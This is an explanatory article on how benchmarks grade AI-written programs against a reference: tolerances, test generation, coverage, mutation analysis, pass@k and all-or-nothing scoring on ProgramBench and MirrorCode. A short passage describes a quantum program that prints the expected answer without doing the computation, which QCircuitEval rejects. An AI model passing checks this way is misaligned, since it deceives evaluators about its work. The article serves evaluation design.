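Suppose a program calculates the variance, a measure of spread, of 1,000 measurements. The reference adds up the squared distances from the mean, divides by 999 and prints 25.0. One candidate does the same but adds the squared distances in a different order. Another mistakenly divides by 1,000.

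| Candidate | Output | Difference | Limit 10⁻¹⁵ | Limit 10⁻⁹ | Limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds in another order | 25.000000000000004 | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Divides by 1,000 | 24.975 | 0.025 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Only the middle limit gives the right verdict on both candidates, because the tightest rejects harmless rounding and the loosest accepts the bug. The verdict also depends on the test input. With ten measurements instead of 1,000, the bug would make the variance 10% too small, and if the true value were 25, even the loosest limit would catch it.

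A fixed limit does not suit numbers of every size. A limit of 10⁻⁹ would accept 0 in place of 10⁻¹², but near 10¹² it would reject the smallest possible rounding difference, since neighbouring numbers in the standard 64-bit format are about 10⁻⁴ apart there. Graders therefore often use a limit that grows with the reference's answer:

|R(x) − C(x)| ≤ a + r × |R(x)|

Here r is the relative tolerance, such as one part in a billion, and a is a small fixed allowance for answers near zero. Programs can return a special value called NaN ("not a number") after an invalid calculation. A check that fails the candidate only if the difference is greater than the limit would accept NaN as a correct answer, because every ordinary comparison with NaN is false.

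### Comparing neural networks across frameworks

Neural networks do so much arithmetic that moving one to another framework unavoidably introduces rounding differences. Daoudi, Alfonso and Cabot (2025), in *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations*, built a tool that translates network code between PyTorch and TensorFlow by fixed rules, without a language model. They tested it on five networks. For each, they gave the original and the translation the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) and the same random inputs, then recorded the largest difference between corresponding outputs. They did this 100 times for each kind of translation.

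The largest difference was 5.96 × 10⁻⁸. For outputs just below 1, that is the smallest possible gap between two different 32-bit floating-point numbers. This is strong evidence that the translated networks do the same calculation, at least on inputs like these.

As further evidence of equivalence, Daoudi and colleagues also trained each original and its translation separately and compared their accuracy on standard datasets. The largest gap was 0.022, between 0.753 and 0.775 for an image classifier. This evidence is much weaker than the first comparison because training involves random choices, so two runs of the same code can end with different accuracies. Daoudi and colleagues do not report how much the original's accuracy varies between runs, so the gap could be due to chance or a small bug. The first comparison avoided this uncertainty by fixing the weights.

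For T2J-Bench's moves from PyTorch to JAX, Feng and colleagues recorded the original outputs on one type of graphics processor, an H100, and the grader runs each candidate on the same type with the same inputs. They decided against a tolerance because they consider any fixed limit arbitrary and easy to tune. Each comparison gives a similarity from 0 to 1 instead, and the formula depends on what the grader is comparing:

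- For single numbers a and b, such as a network's error on a dataset, the similarity is 1 − 2|a − b| / (|a| + |b|). It reaches 0 when the numbers differ by as much as their average size.
- For arrays of numbers, it is the square root of the product of two scores. One is the cosine of the angle between the arrays, which measures whether they point the same way. The other is 1 − ‖a − b‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ is the length of array a, and it also reflects their size. If a bug doubles every value, the cosine is still 1 but the other score is 2/3, so the similarity is about 0.82.
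- For a language model's scores for each possible next word, the grader turns the scores into probabilities and measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Adding the same constant to every score makes no difference, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

An output scores 0 if it contains NaN or an infinite value, or if the array has the wrong shape. Feng and colleagues allow for floating-point noise down to a score of 0.999 and treat any lower score as a sign of a real difference.

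This gives partial credit sensibly, but anyone who needs a pass or fail still has to choose a cut-off. The buggy variance of 24.975 would have a similarity of 0.999 to the correct 25, which is no worse than a correct program's typical score, so a cut-off loose enough to pass typical correct programs would also pass the bug. A very strict cut-off can reject correct programs. Feng and colleagues' own JAX versions passed every check strictly on only 52 of the 63 tasks.

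Feng and colleagues' method for comparing trained models is better than simply comparing accuracies. Their grader trains a model with the candidate's code and measures its error on data kept out of training. To decide how close this has to be to the original's result, they ran the PyTorch original repeatedly and measured how much its result varied. A candidate within that range gets full marks. Setting the range from the gap between the PyTorch and JAX versions could have hidden a fault in the translation.

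### Random programs and quantum programs

Some programs are supposed to give random results. Fixing the seed makes two runs of one program match, but a rewrite in another language often uses a different random-number generator, so the same seed gives different results. The grader then has to run both programs many times and compare how often each result appears. A fair coin gives at least 60 heads in 100 tosses about 3% of the time, so 60 heads is only weak evidence that a simulated coin is biased, while 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses would leave almost no doubt.

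Quantum programs are usually random by nature. They apply operations called gates to quantum bits, or qubits, then measure the qubits to get a string of 0s and 1s. The gates determine the probability of each string. Conductor Quantum's *QCircuitEval* is a benchmark of 70 tasks for AI-written quantum programs. It simulates each program and compares the result with a target worked out from the task description, not with a stored reference program.

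When the result is a set of probabilities, the benchmark uses Hellinger fidelity. In its usual form, the grader multiplies the two programs' probabilities for each outcome and takes the square root of each product. It then adds up the square roots and squares the total. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no outcome in common score 0. A fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time score 0.99, so a program can score high despite an obvious bias. Each task therefore has its own threshold. If a result is too close to the threshold to tell whether the program passes, the grader reports an error and the program gets no credit.

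Even a perfect match does not show that a quantum program did the requested computation. Conductor Quantum gives the example of a program that is supposed to add two numbers but outputs the expected answer, `0110`, without adding anything. A grader could expose this in an ordinary calculator by trying other numbers, but not if the task fixes the numbers in advance. QCircuitEval therefore also inspects the program's gates and source code, and rejects this program because it contains no adder.

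Measured outputs can also match when the underlying quantum states differ. Two qubits can be in either of these states:

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2

Measuring either one directly gives `00` half the time and `11` half the time, but the minus sign can change the outcome if the program applies more gates before measuring. For some error-correction tasks, QCircuitEval compares the states themselves, so a program with the wrong signs fails even if its measured results look right. The comparison ignores global phase, a factor that multiplies the whole state, because no measurement can detect it.

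Inspecting the gates might fail a valid program built in an unexpected way, which behavioural grading would normally accept. That is reasonable if the task asks for a particular construction, such as a working adder, but not if it asks only for the right probabilities.

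## Building tests that can tell right from wrong

The candidate that rounds badly passes on the lists `1 2`, `4 4 4` and `10 20 40`, however strict the comparison rule is. A test exposes a wrong program only if the input triggers the mistake and the test checks the part of the output that is wrong. Whoever builds the suite has to find such inputs before seeing the candidates, without knowing what mistakes they will contain.

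### Where test inputs come from

The original program's developers have often written tests, which are valuable because developers tend to add one whenever they fix a bug. But Yang and colleagues found no tests in 59 of ProgramBench's 200 projects. Most of the others had mainly unit tests, which call functions inside the program. A candidate with a different structure doesn't have those functions, so unit tests can't grade it. Only 20.5% of ProgramBench's tests come from existing suites, and an AI agent wrote the rest.

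According to Epoch AI, some of MirrorCode's tests come from the original programs' test suites and from real-world data, and others were generated with the help of language models. Real-world data reflects how people use a program, but it may contain few of the odd cases where two programs differ.

A grader can produce as many test inputs as it wants with an input generator, a small program that creates them. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes how LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, uses generators when a contest site keeps its tests private. GPT-4-Turbo reads the problem and writes six generators. Two produce random inputs of various sizes, and four target awkward cases, such as a list whose values are all equal or one that alternates between tiny and huge numbers. LiveCodeBench then runs several human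 solutions that the contest site accepted and treats the output they share as the right answer. The benchmark has about 59 tests per problem on average.

LiveCodeBench drops any input on which the accepted solutions disagree. This avoids penalising a candidate where the right answer is in doubt, but it may also discard excellent tests, such as rare cases that one of the accepted solutions gets wrong. A grader with a single designated reference can keep such inputs, because the reference's output is right by definition.

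Jain's R2E system applies the same idea to single functions taken from GitHub projects. These functions may need particular files or custom objects to run, so GPT-4-Turbo writes a harness, which is code that sets these up, calls both the original function and the AI-written one with the same arguments, and compares the results. R2E checks the harness by using the original function in both places. If the results don't match, the harness is faulty. Only about half of the harnesses passed this check, even when the prompt included the parts of the project that the function depends on. A quarter of the errors were failed comparisons. Jain explains that a simple equality check is often too crude for complex objects, and that the harness may have to compare particular attributes or columns.

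In both systems, the language model supplies the inputs and existing code supplies the outputs. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write both the inputs and the expected outputs. Few of these tests agreed with a known-correct solution. The tests that did agree caught every known wrong submission for 11% of problems from the contest site AtCoder. Tests with random inputs and outputs from a correct solution did so for 23%, which is still low.

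### How ProgramBench builds its tests

ProgramBench's test writer is an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, which can run the original program and read its source code, documentation and existing tests. It works in a loop:

1. Try out the program and write tests that record what it does, adding any suitable tests from the project's own suite.
2. Run the tests and measure line coverage, the share of the original's source lines that run at least once.
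3. Write more tests, aimed at lines that have not run yet.
4. Revise any test that the original program fails or that an automatic checker flags as too weak.
5. Repeat until coverage reaches a target.

Finally, the pipeline deletes every test that the original program does not pass consistently and every test that a dummy program passes. The dummy is a trivially wrong implementation, so a test it can pass is almost useless for grading.

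The coverage loop produces far more tests than simpler methods. When Yang and colleagues asked an agent for a comprehensive suite in one go, they got an average of 28 tests per program. Six separate prompts on topics such as help text and configuration files raised the average to 52. The loop produced a median of 750.

The automatic checker uses patterns in the test code to flag tests that check only whether the exit code is 0, accept either of two outputs, or search the output for a string shorter than 15 characters. One flagged test requested a program's help page and checked only the exit code, so a program that printed a blank page would have passed. Another ran a `list` command and looked for an asterisk anywhere in the output.

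Yang and colleagues report that, before the final deletions, the dummy passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests without this feedback and 3.7% with it. Four leading models also had pass rates 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the same tasks when the tests were made with the feedback, although their ranking did not change. Evidently, some of the passes on the weaker tests had gone to programs that didn't do what the tests were meant to check.

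A flagged test can still stay in the final suite, since the pipeline deletes only tests that fail on the original or pass on the dummy. Two of the four examples that Yang and colleagues print seem to break the checker's rules. The zstd test checks only exit codes, but it is still a good test because the exit code has to change after the damage. The DuckDB test is weaker because it checks only for the letters `Bob`, so it would pass a program that printed the name in a garbled table.

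### How much of each program the tests run

Yang and colleagues compared their suites' line coverage with that of the projects' own tests:

| Projects compared | ProgramBench's tests, mean coverage | Developers' tests, mean coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 projects, with developers' tests of any kind | 79.7% | 56.8% |
| 12 projects with a dedicated suite for the whole program's behaviour | 62.2% | 66.1% |

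The comparison over 100 projects makes ProgramBench look better than it should, because its agent was trying to maximise coverage, while developers have other reasons for writing tests and may stop much earlier. The 12 projects are a fairer comparison, because their developers also meant to test the program from the outside. On those projects the generated tests do slightly worse on average, which is still impressive for suites an agent wrote on a budget of a few dollars per program.

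On some projects, the generated tests cover much less code than the developers' tests. Yang and colleagues write that the generated tests' coverage is within 10 percentage points of the developers' on all but two of the 12 projects, but their project-by-project figures show larger shortfalls on four: Doxygen, FFmpeg, lazygit and Typst. (The generated suites' mean in those figures is also 64.5%, not 62.2%.) For Typst, a typesetting program, the generated tests run 66% of the lines and the developers' tests run 85%. For Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, the generated tests run only 13%. A candidate could leave out most of what Doxygen does and still pass them.

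### Several test writers and fewer duplicates

ProgramBench Vetted, the set of 50 tasks from Vetto, uses up to 15 separate test-writing runs for each program, divided among five leading models. Automatic checks then remove tests that the original program fails, that a dummy program passes, or that give varying results. A later stage removes duplicate tests and tests whose behaviour another test already covers.

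Duplicates matter most when the score is the share of tests passed. If 15 runs each produce a test of the same help page, a candidate gets 15 marks for reproducing that one page. When a candidate must pass every test, an exact duplicate can't catch a wrong program that the original test would miss, but it adds another chance of a random failure. Duplicates also make a suite look more thorough than it is.

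Removing redundant tests takes care, because two tests can look alike and still catch different faults. For example, `1 2` and `0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1` both check the averaging tool's mean for a short list. Someone tidying up the suite might reasonably keep only the simpler `1 2` and lose the second test, which exposes the rounding error.

### The chance that random tests miss a difference

Suppose a candidate gives the wrong output on a share d of the inputs that a generator produces. One random test has a chance d of hitting such an input and a chance 1 − d of missing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all m of them miss is 1 − d multiplied by itself m times:

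P(all m tests miss) = (1 − d)ᵐ

| Share of inputs affected (d) | Number of tests (m) | Chance that every test misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects a fraction d of inputs needs about 3/d tests. That is about 300 tests for a fault that affects one input in 100, and 30,000 for one that affects one input in 10,000.

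Ravuri and Amarasinghe give the same formula and conclude that a few hundred random tests are enough in practice, since most real defects affect a sizeable share of inputs. That is plausible for a first draft, but less so for a program whose author has spent hours testing and fixing it, because testing removes the common faults first.

The share d also depends on the generator. A fault that affects only empty files has a large d if the generator often produces them. If it never does, d is zero and no number of generated tests will find the fault.

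### Why adding tests can stop helping

Real test suites are rarely independent random samples, which can help the grader. A developer who knows that rounding rules differ will test a list with a mean of 0.125 and catch a fault that thousands of random lists might miss. But tests from one author or one generator also tend to have the same gaps. If a test writer never uses a list longer than five numbers, even 500 tests won't find a fault that appears only in lists of eight or more.

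Ma and colleagues borrow a formula from survey statistics to estimate the effect. If ρ is the average correlation between one test catching a fault and another catching it, then n tests are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take the fault that affects 1% of inputs, and suppose that ρ is just 0.01. The 300 tests are then worth about 75, and the chance that they all miss rises from 5% to about 47%. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, which here is 100. Even an unlimited number of tests would miss the fault about 37% of the time.

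Random tests from a fixed generator will eventually expose a fault in a fixed candidate program, provided that the generator draws its inputs independently and sometimes produces one that triggers the fault. The limit on detection makes more sense as an average over many generators and faults, because some generators never produce an input that triggers a particular fault. Ma and colleagues saw detection level off below 100% when they ran random tests against wrong solutions that people had submitted to programming contests.

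Better-chosen inputs helped more than extra ones. In one comparison on AtCoder problems, 100 random tests per problem caught 83% of the wrong submissions. Ma and colleagues had a language model study correct human solutions and pairs of failed and corrected attempts, then write test generators that target the mistakes people make. With these generators, 50 tests per problem caught 94%. The method needs many examples of human mistakes, which contest sites have but a grader testing a copy of FFmpeg does not.

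Tests written by language models may also share blind spots with the programs they grade. Ma and colleagues found that models' mistakes cluster together much more than people's do, and that suites built mainly from model-generated data were worse at catching human mistakes. They also found that models' solutions easily passed tests the models had written themselves. A reference program removes part of this problem by supplying the expected outputs, so a test can no longer contain the same wrong answer as the candidate. But a model still chooses the inputs, and if it is similar to the model that wrote the candidate, both may overlook the same unusual case and leave it untested. Using five models, as Vetto does, should reduce this risk, but models trained on much the same code may still miss the same cases.

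### The rounding error at full line coverage

The averaging tool shows how much the result can depend on which inputs are chosen. The two programs can differ only on a tie, when the mean is halfway between two values they can print. For a list of n whole numbers with sum S, this happens when 100 × S/n is a whole number plus a half.

For lists of one, two, four, five or ten numbers, 200/n is an even whole number, so 200 × S/n is always even and there is never a tie. With three numbers, 200 × S/3 is a whole number only if S is a multiple of 3, and then it is also even. So a suite made entirely of lists of one to five numbers, or of ten, cannot expose the difference, no matter how many tests it contains.

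With eight numbers, 200 × S/8 is 25 × S, which is odd whenever S is odd. Whether the two programs then disagree depends on the remainder when S is divided by 8:

| Remainder | Decimal part of the mean | Reference prints | Candidate prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .125 | .12 | .13 |
| 3 | .375 | .38 | .38 |
| 5 | .625 | .62 | .63 |
| 7 | .875 | .88 | .88 |
| 0, 2, 4 or 6 | .00, .25, .50 or .75 | the same | the same |

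If all eight remainders are equally likely, two in eight expose the difference, so d is 25%. Ten random lists of eight numbers would all miss it only about 6% of the time. Longer lists can be worse. With 16 numbers d falls to 12.5%, and with 17 it is zero, because ties occur only when the length of the list is a multiple of eight. If a generator picks lengths from one to ten with equal probability, d is 2.5%, and a 95% chance of catching the error takes about 120 tests.

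Line coverage does not help the grader find any of this. The reference may do its rounding in a single line that runs for every valid list, so the test `1 2` would already run it. The three-list suite could then cover every line that handles valid input and still pass the wrong candidate. Branch coverage, which R2E uses, measures whether the tests have taken each path at every decision in the code. It would not help either, because a program that calls a standard rounding routine has no decision of its own at that point.

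Low coverage shows that the tests are incomplete. If 87% of Doxygen's lines never run, the tests cannot check what those lines do. High coverage shows only that the covered lines ran. The inputs may not have been ones that trigger a bug, and the tests may not have checked the results. ProgramBench also measures coverage on the original program's code, not the candidate's. Even when the tests run every line of the original, a candidate can contain a faulty special case that they never reach, such as a shortcut for very long lists.

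*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls coverage a weak proxy for finding faults. It cites Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found that coverage is not strongly correlated with a test suite's effectiveness when the number of tests is held fixed. Larger suites tend to run more lines and catch more faults, so coverage can look more useful than it is.

Mutation analysis is a much stricter check than rejecting a dummy. The grader makes small deliberate changes to the reference and counts how many of the altered programs the tests reject. For the averaging tool, one obvious change is to round halves up, which makes the program behave exactly like the wrong candidate. The altered program would pass the three-list suite, so the grader would know that a test was missing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* also describes a system at Meta that plants faults of a chosen type and then generates tests to catch them.

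Mutation analysis takes more computing than measuring coverage, because the grader has to run tests on every altered program. An altered program that passes every test does not always reveal a gap in the tests, because some changes make no difference to behaviour. No general procedure can identify all such changes, for the same reason that none can decide whether two programs are equivalent. The analysis also covers only the kinds of fault that somebody chose to plant. If nobody alters the rounding rule, the three-list suite could reject every altered program and still pass the candidate that prints `0.13`.

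## Turning many test results into one pass or fail

After running a test suite, a grader has hundreds or thousands of results for one candidate and must turn them into a grade. ProgramBench and MirrorCode both use the strictest possible rule, under which a candidate passes only if it passes every test.

The main alternative is to report the share of tests passed. A candidate that fails one of 800 tests scores 99.9%, but under the all-tests rule it fails, just like a candidate that fails all 800.

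### The case for requiring every test

Equivalence is all-or-nothing by definition. If the tests are sound, a single failure shows that a program isn't equivalent to the reference, even if it passes 99.9% of them. This justifies requiring a program to pass every test only if the grader wants to know whether the two are equivalent. Equivalence matters a great deal to somebody replacing a program that other software relies on, but much less to somebody asking how far an AI got with a difficult job.

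One failed test can also reveal a basic flaw, as Yang and colleagues point out. The zstd test described earlier damages an archive and requires the program to detect the damage. A candidate that never checks its archives could pass every test that packs and unpacks intact files and fail only this one. It would then unpack a user's damaged backup without any warning. But another candidate's only failure might be a misspelt word in a help page. So it makes sense to examine every failed test without assuming that every failure is serious.

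The strongest practical argument against reporting the share of tests passed is that it depends on how many tests each feature happened to get, and nobody chooses those numbers to match what matters to users. ProgramBench's test writer keeps adding tests to reach more lines of code, so features with more code tend to get more tests. On the benchmark's website, Yang and colleagues add that every task includes very simple tests, such as whether an option exists or what `--help` does. They say that reporting an average share would therefore be "extremely misleading".

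A pass-or-fail result is easy to compare and to use as a reward in training. Readers can understand "the model fully rebuilt 20 of 200 programs" with little explanation, but to interpret "the model passed 71% of tests" they need to know which tests it passed. A model rewarded only for full passes also can't raise its reward by passing just the easy tests.

A model trained with a pass-or-fail reward may rarely earn it. If the model has a 1% chance of fully solving a task, 16 attempts will all fail about 85% of the time. Every attempt then gets zero, so the rewards don't show which was best. Scoring attempts by the share of tests passed would still rank them. Yang and colleagues accept that graded scores are useful for diagnosing and improving models, and object only to using them as the benchmark's main result.

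### Two candidates that pass 760 of 800 tests

Suppose a program has 20 features and the suite has 40 tests for each. Candidate A lacks one rarely used feature and fails all 40 of that feature's tests. Candidate B has every feature but makes small mistakes in each, failing two tests per feature. Both pass 760 of 800 tests, or 95%.

Most users would prefer A, because they may never need the missing feature, while B could give them a wrong answer at any time. The share of tests passed does not reflect this difference.

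Now suppose the test writer adds 200 near-copies of one test that A passes and B fails:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 760 of 800 (95%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| With 200 near-copies | 960 of 1,000 (96%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |
| Verdict under the all-tests rule | Fail both times | Fail both times |

The two programs' scores now differ by 20 percentage points, although neither program has changed. If the near-copies had been of a test that both programs pass, both scores would have risen to 96%.

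Repeating a test doesn't change the all-tests verdict, because it adds no new requirement. That is an advantage, but the rule is no better than the share of tests passed at showing that A is the more useful program. The verdict also depends partly on the suite's size. Adding tests of new behaviour can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse, so a program is harder to pass with thousands of varied tests than with a few hundred.

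One mistake can also fail many tests at once. If a candidate prints a stray line before all its output, it fails almost every exact-match test, although a programmer could fix the mistake in a minute. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* thought something had to be broken because Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.9% where Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranks lower on the benchmark overall, scored 71.5%. The cause is unknown, but a mistake like this might explain the gap. A very low share of passed tests is weak evidence that a program is mostly missing.

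### Combining verdicts from several attempts

An AI agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so researchers often run it several times. A common summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it for one task, a grader makes n attempts, counts the number c that pass, and calculates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In this formula, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and is unrelated to a candidate's output C(x). The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Chen and colleagues used this formula to score models on HumanEval.

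Suppose an agent makes ten attempts and three pass. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

The formula is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. The simpler calculation 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83%, is too low on average because it treats the observed 30% as the exact chance of success when that figure is uncertain. Even with the formula, one estimate from ten attempts is rough. If two attempts had passed instead of three, the estimate for k = 5 would have been 78%.

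A high pass@5 is useful if someone can tell which of the five attempts passed, for instance by running the tests. For a user who has no tests and takes the first program, pass@1 is the relevant score. An agent that solves half of its tasks every time and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent with a 50% chance on every task. Their pass@5 scores are 50% and 97%, although the first agent is more reliable on the tasks it solves.

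A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts pass. For k = 5, the consistent agent scores 50% and the other about 3%. CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026) lists both measures for 151 tasks with three attempts each, along with the share of all attempts that passed. It ranks agents by pass@3. The top agent in June 2026 scored 37.7%, meaning it solved 57 of the 151 tasks at least once.

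Pass@k doesn't measure how close the failed attempts came, since each attempt counts only as a pass or a fail. When the tests are weak, each extra attempt is also another chance for a wrong program to pass, so some of the rise from pass@1 to pass@5 may be false passes.

### Scores on ProgramBench and MirrorCode

When ProgramBench came out in May 2026, none of the nine models Yang and colleagues tested fully solved any of its 200 tasks. So on the main score, Claude Opus 4.7 tied with GPT 5 mini, a small model that cost three cents per task.

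The models did differ in the share of tests they passed. Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Six of the nine models didn't reach 95% on any task, so even this looser threshold couldn't distinguish those six from each other, and only the full distribution of shares could. Across all models, 207 of the 1,800 runs passed at least 75% of their tests.

Yang and colleagues also needed the graded scores for an experiment in which they had models write each program in a different language from the original, to check whether the models were reciting code they remembered. The scores of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 dropped noticeably, while those of the three GPT models rose by 4.2%. A count of full solves could not have shown a drop, since every model was already at zero.

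A leaderboard that Yang and colleagues updated on 11 May includes the first full solve. "High" and "extra high" refer to how much reasoning the model does.

| Model | Tasks fully solved, of 200 | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 (extra high) | 1 | 27 |
| GPT 5.5 (high) | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (extra high) | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 5 |
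| GPT 5.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |

The first task solved was cmatrix, a terminal animation. John Yang told Snorkel AI that it was one of the easiest, and that GPT 5.5 wrote its version entirely in Python, unlike the original. The top two rows tie on full solves, but the extra reasoning nearly tripled the number of near-solves. With so few full solves, a difference of one task is weak evidence that one model is better. Some gaps in near-solves are just as small, such as the one between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. These scores are from May, and later models may well do much better.

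On MirrorCode, the all-tests rule separated models well. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 56% of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. Failed rebuilds typically passed at least 90% of their tests. If every failed rebuild had passed exactly 90%, the average shares of tests passed would be 95.6%, 94.4% and 93.2%, and the gap between the best and worst of the three models would shrink from 24 percentage points to 2.4.

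The best score for separating models therefore depends on how good the models are at the tasks. Graded scores are more useful when almost every attempt fails. When most attempts come close, counting full solves can separate models whose graded scores are nearly the same.

The same model scores differently on the two benchmarks because their tasks and conditions differ. MirrorCode uses programs that its developers considered fair to copy, lets agents check their work against visible tests, and allows far more computing. Running Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per task on ProgramBench and $251 on one MirrorCode program. ProgramBench's limits on time and steps rarely ended a run, since agents chose to submit in 98.1% of runs. But an agent that can't see any tests may stop without knowing that its program still has faults.

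MirrorCode's current leaderboard uses a different set-up, so its scores cannot be compared with those The Decoder reports. Epoch AI now leaves out the small programs and runs 15 larger ones in two languages, three times each. It reports the average rate of full solves, which is a form of pass@1.

### The gotree rebuilds

The $251 program was Claude Opus 4.7's copy of gotree, the bioinformatics toolkit whose best rebuilds passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Under the all-tests rule, the copy fails, as an empty file would. The original has about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it, and Opus 4.7 took 14 hours.

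Epoch AI says in its main text that Opus 4.7 "solved" the task, but explains in a note that the best rebuilds do not strictly solve it. Both statements are reasonable, depending on whether the aim is a useful toolkit or an exact copy. But a script that relied on the failing date command would get different results from the copy, and its user could not tell that from a score of 99.95%.

The best way to report a case like this is to give the verdict and describe the failure, as in "Fails one test, on an unusual date edit." Readers can then decide whether the failure matters to them. Describing every failure is impractical when a program fails 40 tests, so benchmarks need another way to describe partial success.

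Several rebuilds failing on the same edge case is also a reason to check the test. The behaviour might be hard to discover from the documentation and examples, or the models might share a weakness. Either way, the grader shouldn't drop the test merely because every rebuild fails it, since hard tests sometimes check important behaviour.

### A 95% threshold

A grader could accept any candidate that passes at least 95% of its tests. ProgramBench reports this as "almost resolved", and Yang and colleagues treat it as a temporary aid until the number of full solves is large enough to separate all the models. They object to making it the main score because the number of failures it tolerates depends on the size of the suite:

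| ProgramBench suite | Tests | Failures allowed at 95% | Failures allowed at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 224 | 11 | 2 |
| Median | 770 | 38 | 7 |
| Largest | 14,645 | 732 | 146 |

A program could lack an entire feature and stay within these limits. In the example with 20 features, candidates A and B both pass at exactly 95%. After the test writer adds the near-copies, A still passes and B fails. The threshold therefore has the same weakness as the share it is based on, and a small change in the suite can now flip the verdict.

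A threshold protects against a few unfair or unstable tests. It makes most sense when the grader suspects that some tests are bad but can't find them. If the grader can find them, removing them is better, because a threshold also lets programs with real mistakes pass.

### Weighted tests

Another way to improve the share is to give some tests more weight, as *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests. In the original 800-test example, suppose each test of the rare feature is worth 1 point and every other test is worth 100. Candidate A then scores 99.9% and B 95%, which matches what most users would prefer.

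But somebody has to choose the weights, and a rarely used feature can still be important. People seldom restore a database from a backup, but when they do, they need it to work. Usage records could help estimate how often people use a feature, but not how important it is.

A simpler version gives each feature equal weight, however many tests it has. The 200 near-copies then leave A's score at 95%. B's score falls only to 91%, instead of 76%, because all the near-copies belong to one feature. The grader still has to decide what counts as a feature, and splitting one command into two features doubles its weight.

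### Publishing the whole distribution

A benchmark can also avoid choosing a single cut-off. For any fraction t, let F(t) be the share of tasks on which a model passes at least that fraction of the tests. Plotting F for every t from 0 to 1 gives a curve that contains all the usual summaries:

- F(1) is the share of tasks fully solved.
- F(0.95) is the share of tasks almost solved.
- The area under the curve is the average share of tests passed.

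Yang and colleagues plot the same information for their nine models. A database at Stanford records the share of tests passed for each model and task in their published runs, and whether each run met either threshold. Readers can use data like this to apply their own cut-off.

The curve doesn't solve the problem of uneven tests, because each point still depends on how many tests each feature got. Two models' curves can also cross, with one model ahead at 75% and the other at 100%. The curve alone then doesn't show which model is better, which is inconvenient for a leaderboard that has to rank them.

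### DIFUZZI's similarity score

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, present a tool that gives a graded score to a single candidate. It generates test inputs, runs the reference and the candidate on each, and calculates:

similarity = (inputs with the same outcome) / (all inputs tried)

Two programs have the same outcome if their outputs are identical or if both fail. The tool can also give a yes-or-no verdict, which is yes only if the similarity is exactly 1. Dristi and Dwyer argue that a graded score gives more useful feedback to someone debugging a program or improving it step by step.

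They tested the tool on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs from five coding benchmarks, and compared its scores with how often each pair agreed on the benchmark's own tests. Both measures ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they asked language models to judge similarity, the best one reached 0.86. This is good evidence that the tool's score doesn't depend much on the exact choice of inputs, at least for small programs and reasonable sets of tests. The correlation doesn't show how useful a program with a similarity of 0.95 would be.

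The choice of inputs can greatly change an individual program's similarity. By the earlier calculations, the candidate that rounds halves up would have a similarity of about 0.975 on random lists of one to ten numbers, 0.75 on lists of eight numbers and 1 on lists of one to five. A yes-or-no verdict also depends on the inputs, but the candidate would get the same verdict on the first two sets if the grader tried enough lists.

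Menet and colleagues offer a statistical argument for graded scores. Suppose two programs agree on 95% of the inputs that a test writer might produce, and a grader tries ten of those inputs at random. The grader can record a graded score, which is the share of the ten on which the programs agree, or a strict score, which is 1 if they agree on all ten and 0 otherwise. Menet and colleagues compare such scores by their signal-to-noise ratio, the square of a score's average divided by its variance. In this example the ratio is 190 for the graded score and about 1.5 for the strict one. They prove that with m tests the graded score's ratio is always at least m² times the strict score's.

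This matters for the problem they study, picking the best of several AI-written programs when there is no trusted reference. In their experiments with seven models, selection based on graded similarity consistently beat selection based on strict agreement. The result is less relevant to a grader who has a reference and is checking whether a candidate is equivalent to it. The share measures precisely how often the programs differ, but this grader needs to know whether they differ at all.

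### Whether the all-tests rule adds information

A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objected more broadly that anyone can make a benchmark look harder by grouping questions together and failing a model that gets any of them wrong. The score then stays near zero for longer and rises more steeply, but the researcher learns nothing new about the model. The commenter would rather see the full distribution of tests passed.

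The earlier calculation for random failures also shows how strong this effect can be. Here a candidate has the same independent chance of passing each of 770 tests:

| Chance of passing each test | Chance of passing all 770 |
|---|---|
| 90% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 46% |
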